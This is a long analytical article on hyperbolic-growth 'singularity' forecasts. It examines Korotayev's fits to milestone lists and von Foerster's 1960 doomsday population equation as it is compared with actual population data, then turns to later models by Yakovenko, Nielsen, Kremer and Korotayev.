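| Years before t* | Wait for the next (years) | Rate × remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 970 million | 2.4 |
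| 1.3 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.2 |
| 210 million | 190 million | 1.1 |
| 16 million | 16 million | 1.0 |
| 63,000 | 27,000 | 2.4 |
| 36,000 | 35,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,600 | 270 | 5.9 |
| 1,300 | – | – |

Applying Korotayev's method to these seven rates gives an exponent of 1.06 and an R² of 0.991. If the dates were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at ten billion years, one billion, 100 million and so on, r would always be 0.1, and both the exponent and R² would be exactly 1.

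The exponents that most impressed Korotayev are his least surprising results. For the exponent to reach even 1.1, each wait between milestones would have to take up a share of the remaining time that differed more than sixfold between the oldest and newest milestones. That share can't exceed 100%, which leaves little room for such a change.

The good fit does rule out milestones at equal intervals. If the 27 milestones had come one every 385 million years, the rate would be constant and the hyperbola would not fit at all. A good fit therefore means that the events are spread fairly evenly over *logarithmic* time. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derives the same result for Kurzweil's countdown charts. If the ratio between successive dates is constant, the wait after each event is proportional to its distance from the present. To get Kurzweil's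 straight line, someone compiling a list only has to draw a timeline with marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, and put about the same number of events between each mark and the next.

Random spacing can't explain the whole result, because the points on the Modis–Kurzweil list are much more regular than chance would make them. If 27 events were scattered at random over eight powers of ten, R² should average about 0.96, and a typical point would miss the line by a factor of nearly three. The points on the list typically miss it by only about 20%.

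Modis's procedure probably accounts for some of that regularity. For his 2025 list, which combines 128 events, he again averaged clusters of events in time bins that grow geometrically towards the past. This merges events that lie close together on a logarithmic scale, which removes the short gaps that would worsen the fit. Panov did not use bins, but he was looking for revolutions that separate distinct phases, so he was also unlikely to list two events close together.

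### How few milestones decide the date

Korotayev's formula gives a separate estimate of the singularity date, t*, for each milestone. If a milestone came in year t and the next followed w years later, then t* = t + Cw. The table uses Korotayev's constant, C = 2.054, and Modis's dates. This calculation is not in Korotayev's paper.

| Milestone | Time to next milestone | Singularity date it implies |
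|---|---|---|
| First cells with nuclei | 1 billion years | 54 million years from now |
| First stone tools | 1.645 million years | 1.2 million years from now |
| Agriculture, 9000 BCE | 6,093 years | 3515 |
| Greek city states and Buddha, about 440 BCE | 997 years | 1611 |
| Zero and the fall of Rome, 560 | 901 years | 2411 |
| Printing and the Renaissance, 1461 | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 years | 2032 |
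| Modern physics and the automobile, 1900 | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor and Sputnik, 1950 | 45 years | 2042 |

The older milestones miss the curve by similar percentages to the recent ones, but the same percentage of a longer time is a larger error in years. With a typical error of 20%, the 1950 milestone can locate t* to within about 16 years, the 1775 milestone to within about 50, and the stone tools to within about 440,000. In the least-squares fit, the 1950 milestone therefore has about two thirds of the influence on the date, and the last three together have more than 98%. Even with C and the exponent held fixed, a scatter of 20% leaves the date uncertain by about 13 years in either direction.

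Ending the list at different points shows the influence of the last entries. These dates come from repeating Korotayev's fit on shortened versions of the list and on a longer one that includes AI, which Modis now counts as a milestone of 2023.

| Last milestone on the list | Wait before it | Best-fitting singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 125 years | About 2044 |
| 1950 | 50 years | About 2005 |
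| 1995 (Korotayev's version) | 45 years | 2029 |
| 2023 (AI added) | 28 years | About 2048 |

One extra milestone moves the singularity by nearly two decades, and leaving one out moves it by even more.

The date also tends to fall close to when the list was compiled. Because C is about 2, the fit puts the singularity roughly as far after the last milestone as that milestone came after the one before it. A list that runs up to the present, with its latest entries a few decades apart, will therefore usually give a singularity within a few decades.

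The earlier calculations that Korotayev describes fit this pattern. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated that the singularity would come in 1921, although a second version gave 2025. Sergey Grinchenko's calculation of 2001 gave 1981, and Panov's of 2005 gave 2004. Every date except Adams's second falls within about twenty years of the calculation's publication. Adams, Grinchenko and Panov used different methods, so they didn't all make the same error.

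Readers of Kurzweil's charts noticed something similar. Kevin Drum wrote in *the singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that the chart put the singularity "right on our doorstep", although Kurzweil had said it was forty years away. Kelly argued on his blog, The Technium, that on a chart with two logarithmic axes the singularity will always appear to be "just about now". This is true of Kurzweil's charts because they count years back from the present, and a logarithmic axis can approach zero but never reach it. Korotayev avoids the problem by letting t* vary, but the last few entries then bring t* back to roughly the same date.

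Bellina and colleagues also estimated the date of the singularity as 2058 ± 18 from the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016 ± 3 from Panov's. Korotayev had found 2029 and 2027 respectively. Bellina and colleagues plotted the waits between milestones on ordinary axes and forced their line through the last point. In such a fit, the oldest milestones largely determine the slope, and the final wait then determines the date.

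Part of the difference comes from their mistakenly counting Modis's "years ago" from 2020 instead of 2000, which moves the 1950 milestone to 1970. Correcting this moves their first date to about 2038, which still leaves 22 years between the two lists. The other list's date had already passed when they published. They conclude that the result "strongly depends on the chosen endpoint of the dataset" and that a reliable estimate is almost impossible.

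### Recent events and human memory

The milestones' even spacing over logarithmic time could reflect how history happened or how people write it down. Recent events have left more records, and compilers divide them more finely. According to the 2006 blog post, someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth. A modern compiler reduces that period to "the Reformation", but keeps radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the transistor as separate events.

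The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this into a rule about memory. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he first lists his own milestones, assuming a human lifetime of 80 years and a singularity in 2040. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, people invented the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before it and agriculture 128 before it, and so on down to the personal computer and the web, half a lifetime before. Each interval is half as long as the last, allowing an error of about 10% in every date.

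He then explains why readers should distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the singularity, so he may have picked patterns that suit his wishes. One of his entries for the years around 2000 is a mathematical theory of universal AI, from his own field, and he asks whether people will still consider it a milestone.

Schmidhuber suspects that people in the past would have found the same pattern ending in their own time. A hypothetical historian in 1525 might have noted printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the sequence would end in 1540. Korotayev's formula with C = 2 gives the same date.

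Schmidhuber suggests that individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets as much space as the period from four to eight. Each doubling of distance into the past would then contribute the same number of remembered events, and their rate would follow a simple hyperbola. The Modis–Kurzweil list has about one milestone per doubling, so a plausible kind of bias would be sufficient to produce the curve. However, Schmidhuber offers no measurements of memory or of history books to show that people actually remember this way, and Schmidhuber (2012) still presents the rule as a question.

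Modis has had similar doubts. In his 2012 chapter, he wrote that the fading of old events in collective memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. He also described a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people in a thousand years would know what either of them was. He included the passage even though, he says, the editor objected vehemently.

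### Which events make the list

Biologists object to the choice of events as well as their number. PZ Myers pointed out that Kurzweil's chart follows the human line through mammals and primates, and that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. Most entries on the Modis–Kurzweil list between the first mammals and modern humans are also stages on the way to *Homo sapiens*, including the first orangutan and the split from chimpanzees. Every living species belongs to a series of ever smaller groups, each of which arose later than the larger one containing it. A list of those groups will therefore lead up to the present whether or not evolution as a whole has accelerated.

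World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* criticises a chart for including the personal computer but omitting spaceflight, the Moon landing, mass extinctions and the steam engine of classical antiquity, which people abandoned because labour was cheap. The list Korotayev used does include Sputnik and the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But every list leaves out abandoned inventions and lost techniques, because compilers record inventions that led to later developments. This makes the past look more like steady progress than it was.

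Historians can also object to how events are grouped, such as the fall of Rome with the rise of Islam, but the shared-axis calculation shows that these choices have little effect on the shape of the curve. Dubious entries are a good reason to distrust the singularity date and the claim that the rate measures progress. Replacing a few of them, however, would barely lower R².

### What the replies answer

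Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked convenient events by pooling 15 lists from other people. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he invented the trend himself, but it doesn't address the bias towards recent events. As Schmidhuber notes, all of Kurzweil's historians are contemporary and presumably share a similar bias. If each list has fewer events the further back it goes, the combined list will too.

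Modis and Panov worked separately, which rules out copying and makes one compiler's personal taste an unlikely explanation. Their agreement is much less striking than it looks, though, because the shared axes forced both exponents to be close to 1. The singularity dates are only two years apart because they depend largely on the final wait in each list, and both lists have a milestone in 1950 and the next in the 1990s, which gives waits of 45 and 41 years. Two people writing around 2000 could easily agree on the milestones of the last fifty years and still share a bias about earlier ones, going back a billion years.

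In 2025 Modis answered his own doubts with two arguments. He thinks the most important milestones should be remembered however old they are. He also argues that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything so important over so short a period. He adds that the importance of most milestones, such as the internet and AI, was obvious at once.

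This deals reasonably well with forgetting, but that is only part of the problem, because a compiler can remember everything since 1450 and still divide the twentieth century more finely than the sixteenth. If only six milestones matter for the forecast, a pattern that goes back hundreds of thousands of years also gives it little support. Modis's new sources have the old problem too. One of his four main data sets is a list of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, and the four scientists who suggested additions had seen his list first.

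World population is the best evidence on Korotayev's side, because no one chooses which people to count the way compilers choose events. If population also followed a hyperbola, acceleration in human history can't be entirely an artefact of memory. But population data cover only the human part of the record, and a real acceleration in population doesn't show that the milestones measure that acceleration. Bellina and colleagues call it a mistake to equate the two patterns, because the hyperbola describes the number of people but only the rate at which milestones occur.

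Korotayev replies by citing Fomin's finding that population grew by a similar factor, around 2.8, between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. But this follows from the two curves. If population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), it grows by a factor of 1/r whenever the time remaining until t* shrinks to a fraction r of its earlier value. Population would therefore grow by a constant factor between any dates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining, even if nothing important happened on those dates.

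The 2006 blog post suggests a middle position. Its author thinks population growth can explain the faster pace of breakthroughs over the last two thousand years, because more people produce more of them, and that the way milestones were selected explains the pattern among the older ones. The author calls this a hunch and doubts that such sparse and arbitrary data are worth a proper test.

### What a fair test would need

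A fair test would have to fix the rules for choosing events before anyone calculates a rate. The rules would need to define what counts as a milestone, when two events count as one, and how to date a process that lasted centuries. Ideally, people who don't know the hypothesis would apply them. Researchers could also compare real lists written in 1600, 1750 and 1900. If the acceleration is a feature of history, all the lists should give about the same date for the singularity. If it comes from the way people remember, later lists should give later dates, as in Schmidhuber's story about 1525.

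The R² of 0.999 also needs to be compared with the scores of randomly generated lists after the same clustering, which are more relevant than the 0.2755 of an exponential curve. If lists of random dates, merged by Modis's method, fit as closely as his real list, there would be no regularity to explain. Modis warned in 2012 that a high correlation doesn't make one curve a good representation of another. Two straight lines, one nearly vertical and one nearly flat, have a perfect correlation.

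The hardest test is to predict milestones that weren't used in the fit. The halving pattern in the Modis–Kurzweil list implied new ones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, while Modis's bell-shaped curve put the next in 2033. So far Modis has recognised one, AI in 2023. Bellina and colleagues move forward one milestone at a time instead of using a continuous curve, and they expect the next in 2045, or in 2025 once Modis's dates are counted from the correct year. AI therefore came within two years of the corrected forecast and within one year of the halving pattern's 2024 date, but Modis has recognised no milestone for 2012 or 2020. One event near two of several forecast dates is weak evidence, and Modis both compiled the list and decided that AI qualifies. Independent judges would have to name the new milestones without knowing the predicted dates. They might also have to wait, since an event that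 in 2023 seems as important as printing may look much less important a century later.

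## World population and the singularity predicted for 13 November 2026

World population is a more reliable record than the milestone lists, and it is the only series in this debate whose singularity date has arrived. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the curve would become infinite in November 2026. Von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

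### How the 1960 equation works

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the growth rate falls as the number of flies rises, and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can do the opposite. Because they communicate and form coalitions, a larger population may cope better with nature and grow faster. The paper assumes that N people have a growth rate of a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. This gives

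dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), so N = K/(t* − t)^k,

where K is another constant. Korotayev later fitted the same kind of power law to milestones.

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, out of encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographic studies. They dropped any that seemed to be copied from one another. The method of least squares then gave t* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, or

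N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differ from this curve by about 7%. An exponent so close to 1 means growth was almost exactly hyperbolic. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and the authors chose the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday and falls on a Friday in 2026. The margin of error ran from 2021 to 2032.

Newspapers often get the growth law wrong. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) describes a population that would "increase exponentially to infinity", but an exponential curve stays finite at every date. The equation gives a growth rate of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. If the rate had stayed at 1.5%, as in exponential growth, the curve would have reached only 7.5 billion by November 2026, fairly close to the real figure of about 8.3 billion.

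### What the authors meant by "doomsday"

"Doomsday" is the paper's name for t*, the date on which N becomes infinite and the "clever population annihilates itself". The authors thought technology would keep supplying enough food, so they expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They did not calculate when people would run out of room, but their formula puts one person on every square yard of land only about nine hours before the singularity.

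The forecast was conditional. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia, and its last section explains how to prevent this. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady at any chosen level. In 1960, holding it steady would have required halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

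It is harder to say how seriously they meant all this. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern draws on von Foerster's papers and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. Von Foerster never admitted in print that the article was partly a joke. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* planned to publish, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke too. MacEachern reads the article as a real argument for deliberate self-regulation, presented with much showmanship.

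### The date Charlemagne would have calculated

The paper also tests its own method. It claims that, with the population evidence available up to their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, according to the paper, the error had shrunk to about 10 years.

As with the milestone curves, the errors shrink mainly because less time remained. They are roughly a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and a seventh for Napoleon and the authors.

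The authors also argued that they were extending their data by only 4%, since 2026 is about 70 years after the last estimate in a record of nearly 2,000 years. But over those 70 years the curve rises from under 3 billion people to infinity. The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, which the authors pointed out is long before the universe began.

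Starting with Charlemagne also made the test easier. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports a calculation by the economist Javier Birchenall that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall concludes that von Foerster mistook the conditions of a particular period for permanent ones.

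### The dispute and the count

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, and the demographer Ansley Coale was among the writers. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended their mathematics and conclusion. They published a longer reply in April 1962 on the difference between projections and forecasts.

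The same year, Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), which quotes him, also reports the demographers' best objection. Population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, yet the formula's doubling time shrinks to zero. This rules out the singularity but is little help in predicting when the curve will fail, because the doubling time falls below nine months only in May 2025, when the formula already gives 120 billion people.

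The forecast lasted much longer than Dorn expected. The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above the curve |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 10% below |
| 2026 | 205 in January, infinite in November | About 8.3 | 96% below in January |

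For three decades, world population was higher than the curve predicted, although critics had thought the curve absurdly high. Birchenall writes that the curve was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later contributions to *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In 1987 the population was about 8% above the curve, down from 13% when Serrin wrote.

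That shrinking lead explains why authors give two dates for the end of hyperbolic growth. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says that the equation remained accurate through 1973, and Korotayev also ends the hyperbola in the early 1970s. SciTechDaily says that population began to fall below the curve around 1993. The earlier date is based on the growth rate and the later one on the number of people. Population began growing more slowly than the curve in the mid-1970s, but it took almost twenty years to lose its lead. Between 1960 and 1975, population grew by 2.0% a year and the curve by 1.7%. Over the next fifteen years, the rates were 1.8% and 2.3%.

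A stricter test puts the end of hyperbolic growth even earlier, in the early 1960s, when the growth rate peaked. In hyperbolic growth, that rate must rise in step with population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that von Foerster's picture was correct at the moment it stopped being correct. No one could have known this in 1960, when the last points in the fit showed faster growth than ever.

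Doubling times show the same reversal. World population took about 37 years to double from 2.5 billion in 1950, but about 50 years to double to its present 8.3 billion.

### The demographic transition

Demographers explain the slowdown by the demographic transition, a change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve. Parents keep having as many children as before, but more of the children survive, so the population grows quickly. Later, birth rates fall too. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to reach the family size they want, and education, city life and contraception usually lower that size. Growth slows as births approach deaths, and the population shrinks if births fall below deaths.

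Inter Press Service's *Ignorar las realidades demográficas* (2026) gives the world's population growth rate as 1.7% in 1950, nearly 2.3% at its peak, about 1.4% at the end of the 20th century and about 0.8% in 2026. Growth slowed because birth rates dropped while people were becoming richer and living longer, not because of hunger or lack of space. A larger population therefore no longer led to faster growth, as the 1960 equation requires.

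The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a cut of this size, and it happened without a worldwide control mechanism. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and the generation now having children is very large.

The current UN projections date from 2024 because the next edition has been delayed until 2027. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* (2024), the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier.

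The UN has moved its projected peak in world population earlier. According to Voronoi, the 2019 edition of its projections had population still growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the latest projects one of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. Some researchers expect a much earlier peak. RZN.info's *Axios* (2026) reports an American Enterprise Institute estimate that fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026 and that population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

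Unlike the 1960 hyperbolic equation, UN projections start from the ages of people already alive and add assumptions about births, deaths and migration. This method has worked well over long periods. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reports that the UN's 1984 projection of when the population would reach eight billion was within a few months of the actual date, November 2022. The 1960 equation gave a date of 2003.

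### One hyperbola or several

The 1960 paper claimed that a single equation described two thousand years of population growth. The physicist Victor Yakovenko tested this on estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He plotted 1/N against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero at t*, and found that growth was hyperbolic for only about three centuries.

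| Period | Type of growth | Singularity date | Population today if it had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential | None | 0.2 billion |
| 3000 BCE–1700 | Faster than exponential | 3130 | 0.8 billion |
| 1700–2000 | Close to hyperbolic | 2030 | About 65 billion |
| Since 2000 | Slowing towards a peak | None | – |

In the first period, population grew by a factor of e in 2,800 years, so it doubled about every 1,900 years. (The paper's abstract gives 2,080 years, but its other numbers fit only 2,800.) People living then would hardly have noticed any growth in a lifetime.

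A single equation covers both of the first two periods:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

When N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential, with T = 2,800 years. As N rises, the second term comes to dominate and growth becomes hyperbolic. The two terms are equal at 390 million people, a level the fitted curve reaches in 1191. The same equation can therefore describe the long acceleration before 1700.

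Yakovenko has to refit the constants for the change around 1700. The new value of C is about a quarter of the old one, so a population of the same size adds people about four times as fast. He attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose almost in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. This fits his explanation, but two smooth, steeply rising series can match closely for many reasons, and the match can't establish which one caused the other.

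Yakovenko's results undermine the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth. Fitting his equation to data up to 1700 puts the singularity in 3130, eleven centuries after the date that the later data give. The old population estimates have changed too. For the year 1, the 1960 equation gives about 95 million people, while Yakovenko's curve, fitted to current estimates, gives about 190 million.

Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, also uses more than one curve. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, Nielsen (2017) argues that population growth over the last two million years followed three successive hyperbolas. The change from the first to a much faster second one took place between 46,000 and 27,000 BCE. The second would have reached infinity in 104 BCE, but growth began to depart from it around 425 BCE, when there were only about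 140 million people. By 510 CE, growth was following a third, slower hyperbola with a singularity in 2037, but it began to depart from that one around 1950.

Nielsen's simpler fit to data for the whole Common Era gives 2045, which matches Kurzweil's date only by coincidence. Treating the same history slightly differently moved Nielsen's estimate of t* by eight years, from 2037 to 2045.

The date also depends on the exponent. Yakovenko cites work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used population data up to 2000 and tried three singularity dates. The best exponent was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Von Foerster's combination of an exponent of 0.99 and a date of 2026 is therefore one of several that describe the past about equally well.

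Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree sharply about the Industrial Revolution. Nielsen maintains that it had no effect on the path of population growth. The line on his chart of 1/N runs straight through the eighteenth century, while Yakovenko's bends clearly in the 1690s. For 1700, Nielsen's curve for the Common Era gives 680 million people and Yakovenko's gives about 600 million. Published estimates for that year cover roughly the same range, so the 1700 figure alone can't settle the disagreement.

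Both accounts contradict a single hyperbola over many millennia. Nielsen's account has two major breaks and a smaller disturbance between 1195 and 1470, which he attributes to five demographic catastrophes. Yakovenko's hyperbola covers 300 of the last 12,000 years. Both also chose their breaks after seeing the data, and any record is easier to fit when the analyst can start a new curve wherever the old one stops fitting.

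Population growth accelerated on either account, since it was much faster in 1900 than in 1000 or 5000 BCE. But the singularity date comes mostly from the modern part of the record. It is close to the singularity dates Korotayev derived from the milestones, but those also depend on a few recent entries, so the agreement is weak evidence that one process has been accelerating since life began.

### What follows a hyperbola

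Since a hyperbola can't show how growth will depart from it near t*, Yakovenko compares two ways of removing the singularity. Sergey Kapitza applied the limit to the number of people added each year:

dN/dt = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²].

Here τ is the number of years before t* at which the limit begins to matter strongly. Far from t*, this is ordinary hyperbolic growth. The yearly increase is greatest at t* and then shrinks, so population levels off. Yakovenko applied the limit to population itself:

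N = C/√[(t* − t)² + τ²].

This formula is also hyperbolic in the distant past, but population peaks at t* and then falls as steeply as it rose. The two formulas give similar values for most of history, but one forecasts a plateau and the other a collapse.

Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because the yearly increase had already peaked by about 2000, while the straight part of the 1/N line points to 2030. In his own fit, with τ = 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. He thinks the length of a human life limits hyperbolic growth. Such growth needs society to change faster and faster, and he expects this to break down when the time left until t* is no longer than a lifetime.

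The forecast already looks doubtful. The UN's estimate of 8.3 billion for 2026 is above his maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The growth rate is a clearer test. His formula gives about 0.4% for 2026, half the actual rate. Under the formula, the world's population would be shrinking by nearly 1.6% a year by 2062, about twice as fast as Japan's is now.

Yakovenko says the peak could come a decade or two late without altering his main findings. A twenty-year delay would move the peak to 2050, still more than thirty years before the UN's date. That gap would barely show on a chart that begins in 10,000 BCE, but it matters a great deal for planning pensions and schools. Yakovenko also organised Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna, which the hub said was partly meant to warn the public about the approaching peak.

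## Feedback models that produce hyperbolic growth

Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that a larger population copes better with nature and so grows faster, but they did not explain why. Without a mechanism, there is no reason to expect growth either to keep following a hyperbola or to depart from it. Later researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and in each one growth produces more of whatever causes it.

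### More people, more inventors

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known model from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that technology limits population. Suppose the world's output is

Y = A N^(1 − λ),

where N is population, A is the level of technology and λ is land's share in production, roughly a third. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per person, A/N^λ, falls as population rises. Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above a certain level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. Population therefore always settles at the size where N^λ = A/ȳ. Better technology produces more people, not richer ones.

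His second assumption is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Anyone can use an invention without using it up, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast:

(dA/dt)/A = gN,

where g is inventiveness per person. Since N^λ rises in step with A, the growth rate of technology is also λ times the growth rate of population. Putting the two together gives

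λ(dN/dt)/N = gN, or dN/dt = (g/λ)N².

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) illustrate it with a population that rises from 10 million to 100 million. The larger population has ten times as many inventors, so its growth rate is ten times higher. Because that rate applies to ten times as many people, the number of people added each year rises a hundredfold.

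*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) provides independent support for the Malthusian assumption. It compares countries before industrialisation and finds that better technology made their populations larger but not significantly richer.

The assumption about inventors is easier to question, because the easiest inventions may come first. Kremer tests a more general equation by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = gNA^θ, in which a lower θ means that existing technology helps less with the next invention. The simple model has θ = 1. In general, the growth rate of population is proportional to N raised to the power 1 − λ(1 − θ), where λ is land's share. If that share is a third and each invention adds only a fixed amount to technology (θ = 0), the power is two thirds and the curve still has a singularity. The singularity disappears only if θ falls to −2.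 Population growth can therefore keep accelerating even if inventing becomes much harder, provided that better technology keeps producing more people.

### Testing the inventor model

Kremer first compared growth rates with population size, using 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. In his best-fitting line, annual growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for every additional billion people, and the line explains 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of his figures with that line.

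| Start of period | Population | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 14 million | 0.07% | 0.005% |
| 500 BCE | 100 million | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.63 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4.45 billion | 1.81% | 2.33% |

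The growth rate clearly rose with population, which a purely exponential process can't explain. But the 92% of variation explained comes mostly from the last two centuries, where the numbers are large. In 3000 BCE, population was growing about 13 times as fast as the line predicts. When Kremer gives more weight to the longer periods, that share falls to 62%. He suggests that early populations may also have grown by settling new land, which the model leaves out.

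His second test uses regions that lost contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, the sea flooded the land bridges and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people make more inventions, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology by 1500, and the technological ranking follows land area exactly. The Old World came first, then the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and could no longer make bone tools. On the still smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

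Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island. That is suggestive, but there are too few regions to separate the effect of population from the effects of other features of a large landmass, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate.

He also tried to predict how densely people lived in each region, after setting g/λ to match the Old World.

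| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Matched in advance |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. Matching the Old World also requires inventiveness about six times as high as the growth rates suggest, and with that value the Old World's population would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer attributes part of the discrepancy to poor estimates of the starting population and to treating Africa south of the Sahara as part of a single connected region.

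### Does everyone share the inventions?

The model treats the world as one pool of inventors, although for most of history a farmer in China could learn nothing from a hunter in Tasmania. Korotayev's *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution* (2005) considers a world population that quadruples but lives in four isolated groups. This population produces four times as many inventions, but each group benefits only from its own, so technology grows no faster than before.

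He answers that most people were not isolated. By the first century CE, more than 90% of humanity lived in a belt of societies from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and ironworking had spread across that belt within a few centuries. Bulk goods did not travel as far, but the model assumes only that ideas did.

Korotayev's own version of the model has two equations:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N and dK/dt = cNK.

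K is the level of technology, bK is the number of people it can support, and c is the growth in technology that each person contributes. Population rises towards bK, which inventors keep raising. Starting from 545 million people in 1650 and calculated year by year, the model reproduces world population up to 1962 with an R² of 0.998. A run from 500 BCE gives 0.997, and one from 10,000 to 500 BCE gives 0.964.

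Korotayev fitted c separately to each run, however, and its value before 500 BCE is about eight times as high as in the run that starts then. He takes this as a sign that the network of societies was transformed in the first millennium BCE. But he also argues that societies became better connected at that time, which should have raised each person's contribution to shared technology instead of cutting it to an eighth. The high R² values don't reveal this problem because each run has its own constant.

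### Literacy and smaller families

The models so far have no way to slow down. Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina added one with a third equation:

dN/dt = aSN(1 − L)

dS/dt = bNS

dL/dt = cSL(1 − L)

S is the surplus each person produces beyond subsistence, and L is the share of people who can read, used as a measure of education in general. The constants a, b and c are new. Surplus speeds up population growth and pays for schooling. Educated people, especially women, have fewer children, so the factor 1 − L reduces population growth towards zero as literacy approaches 100%.

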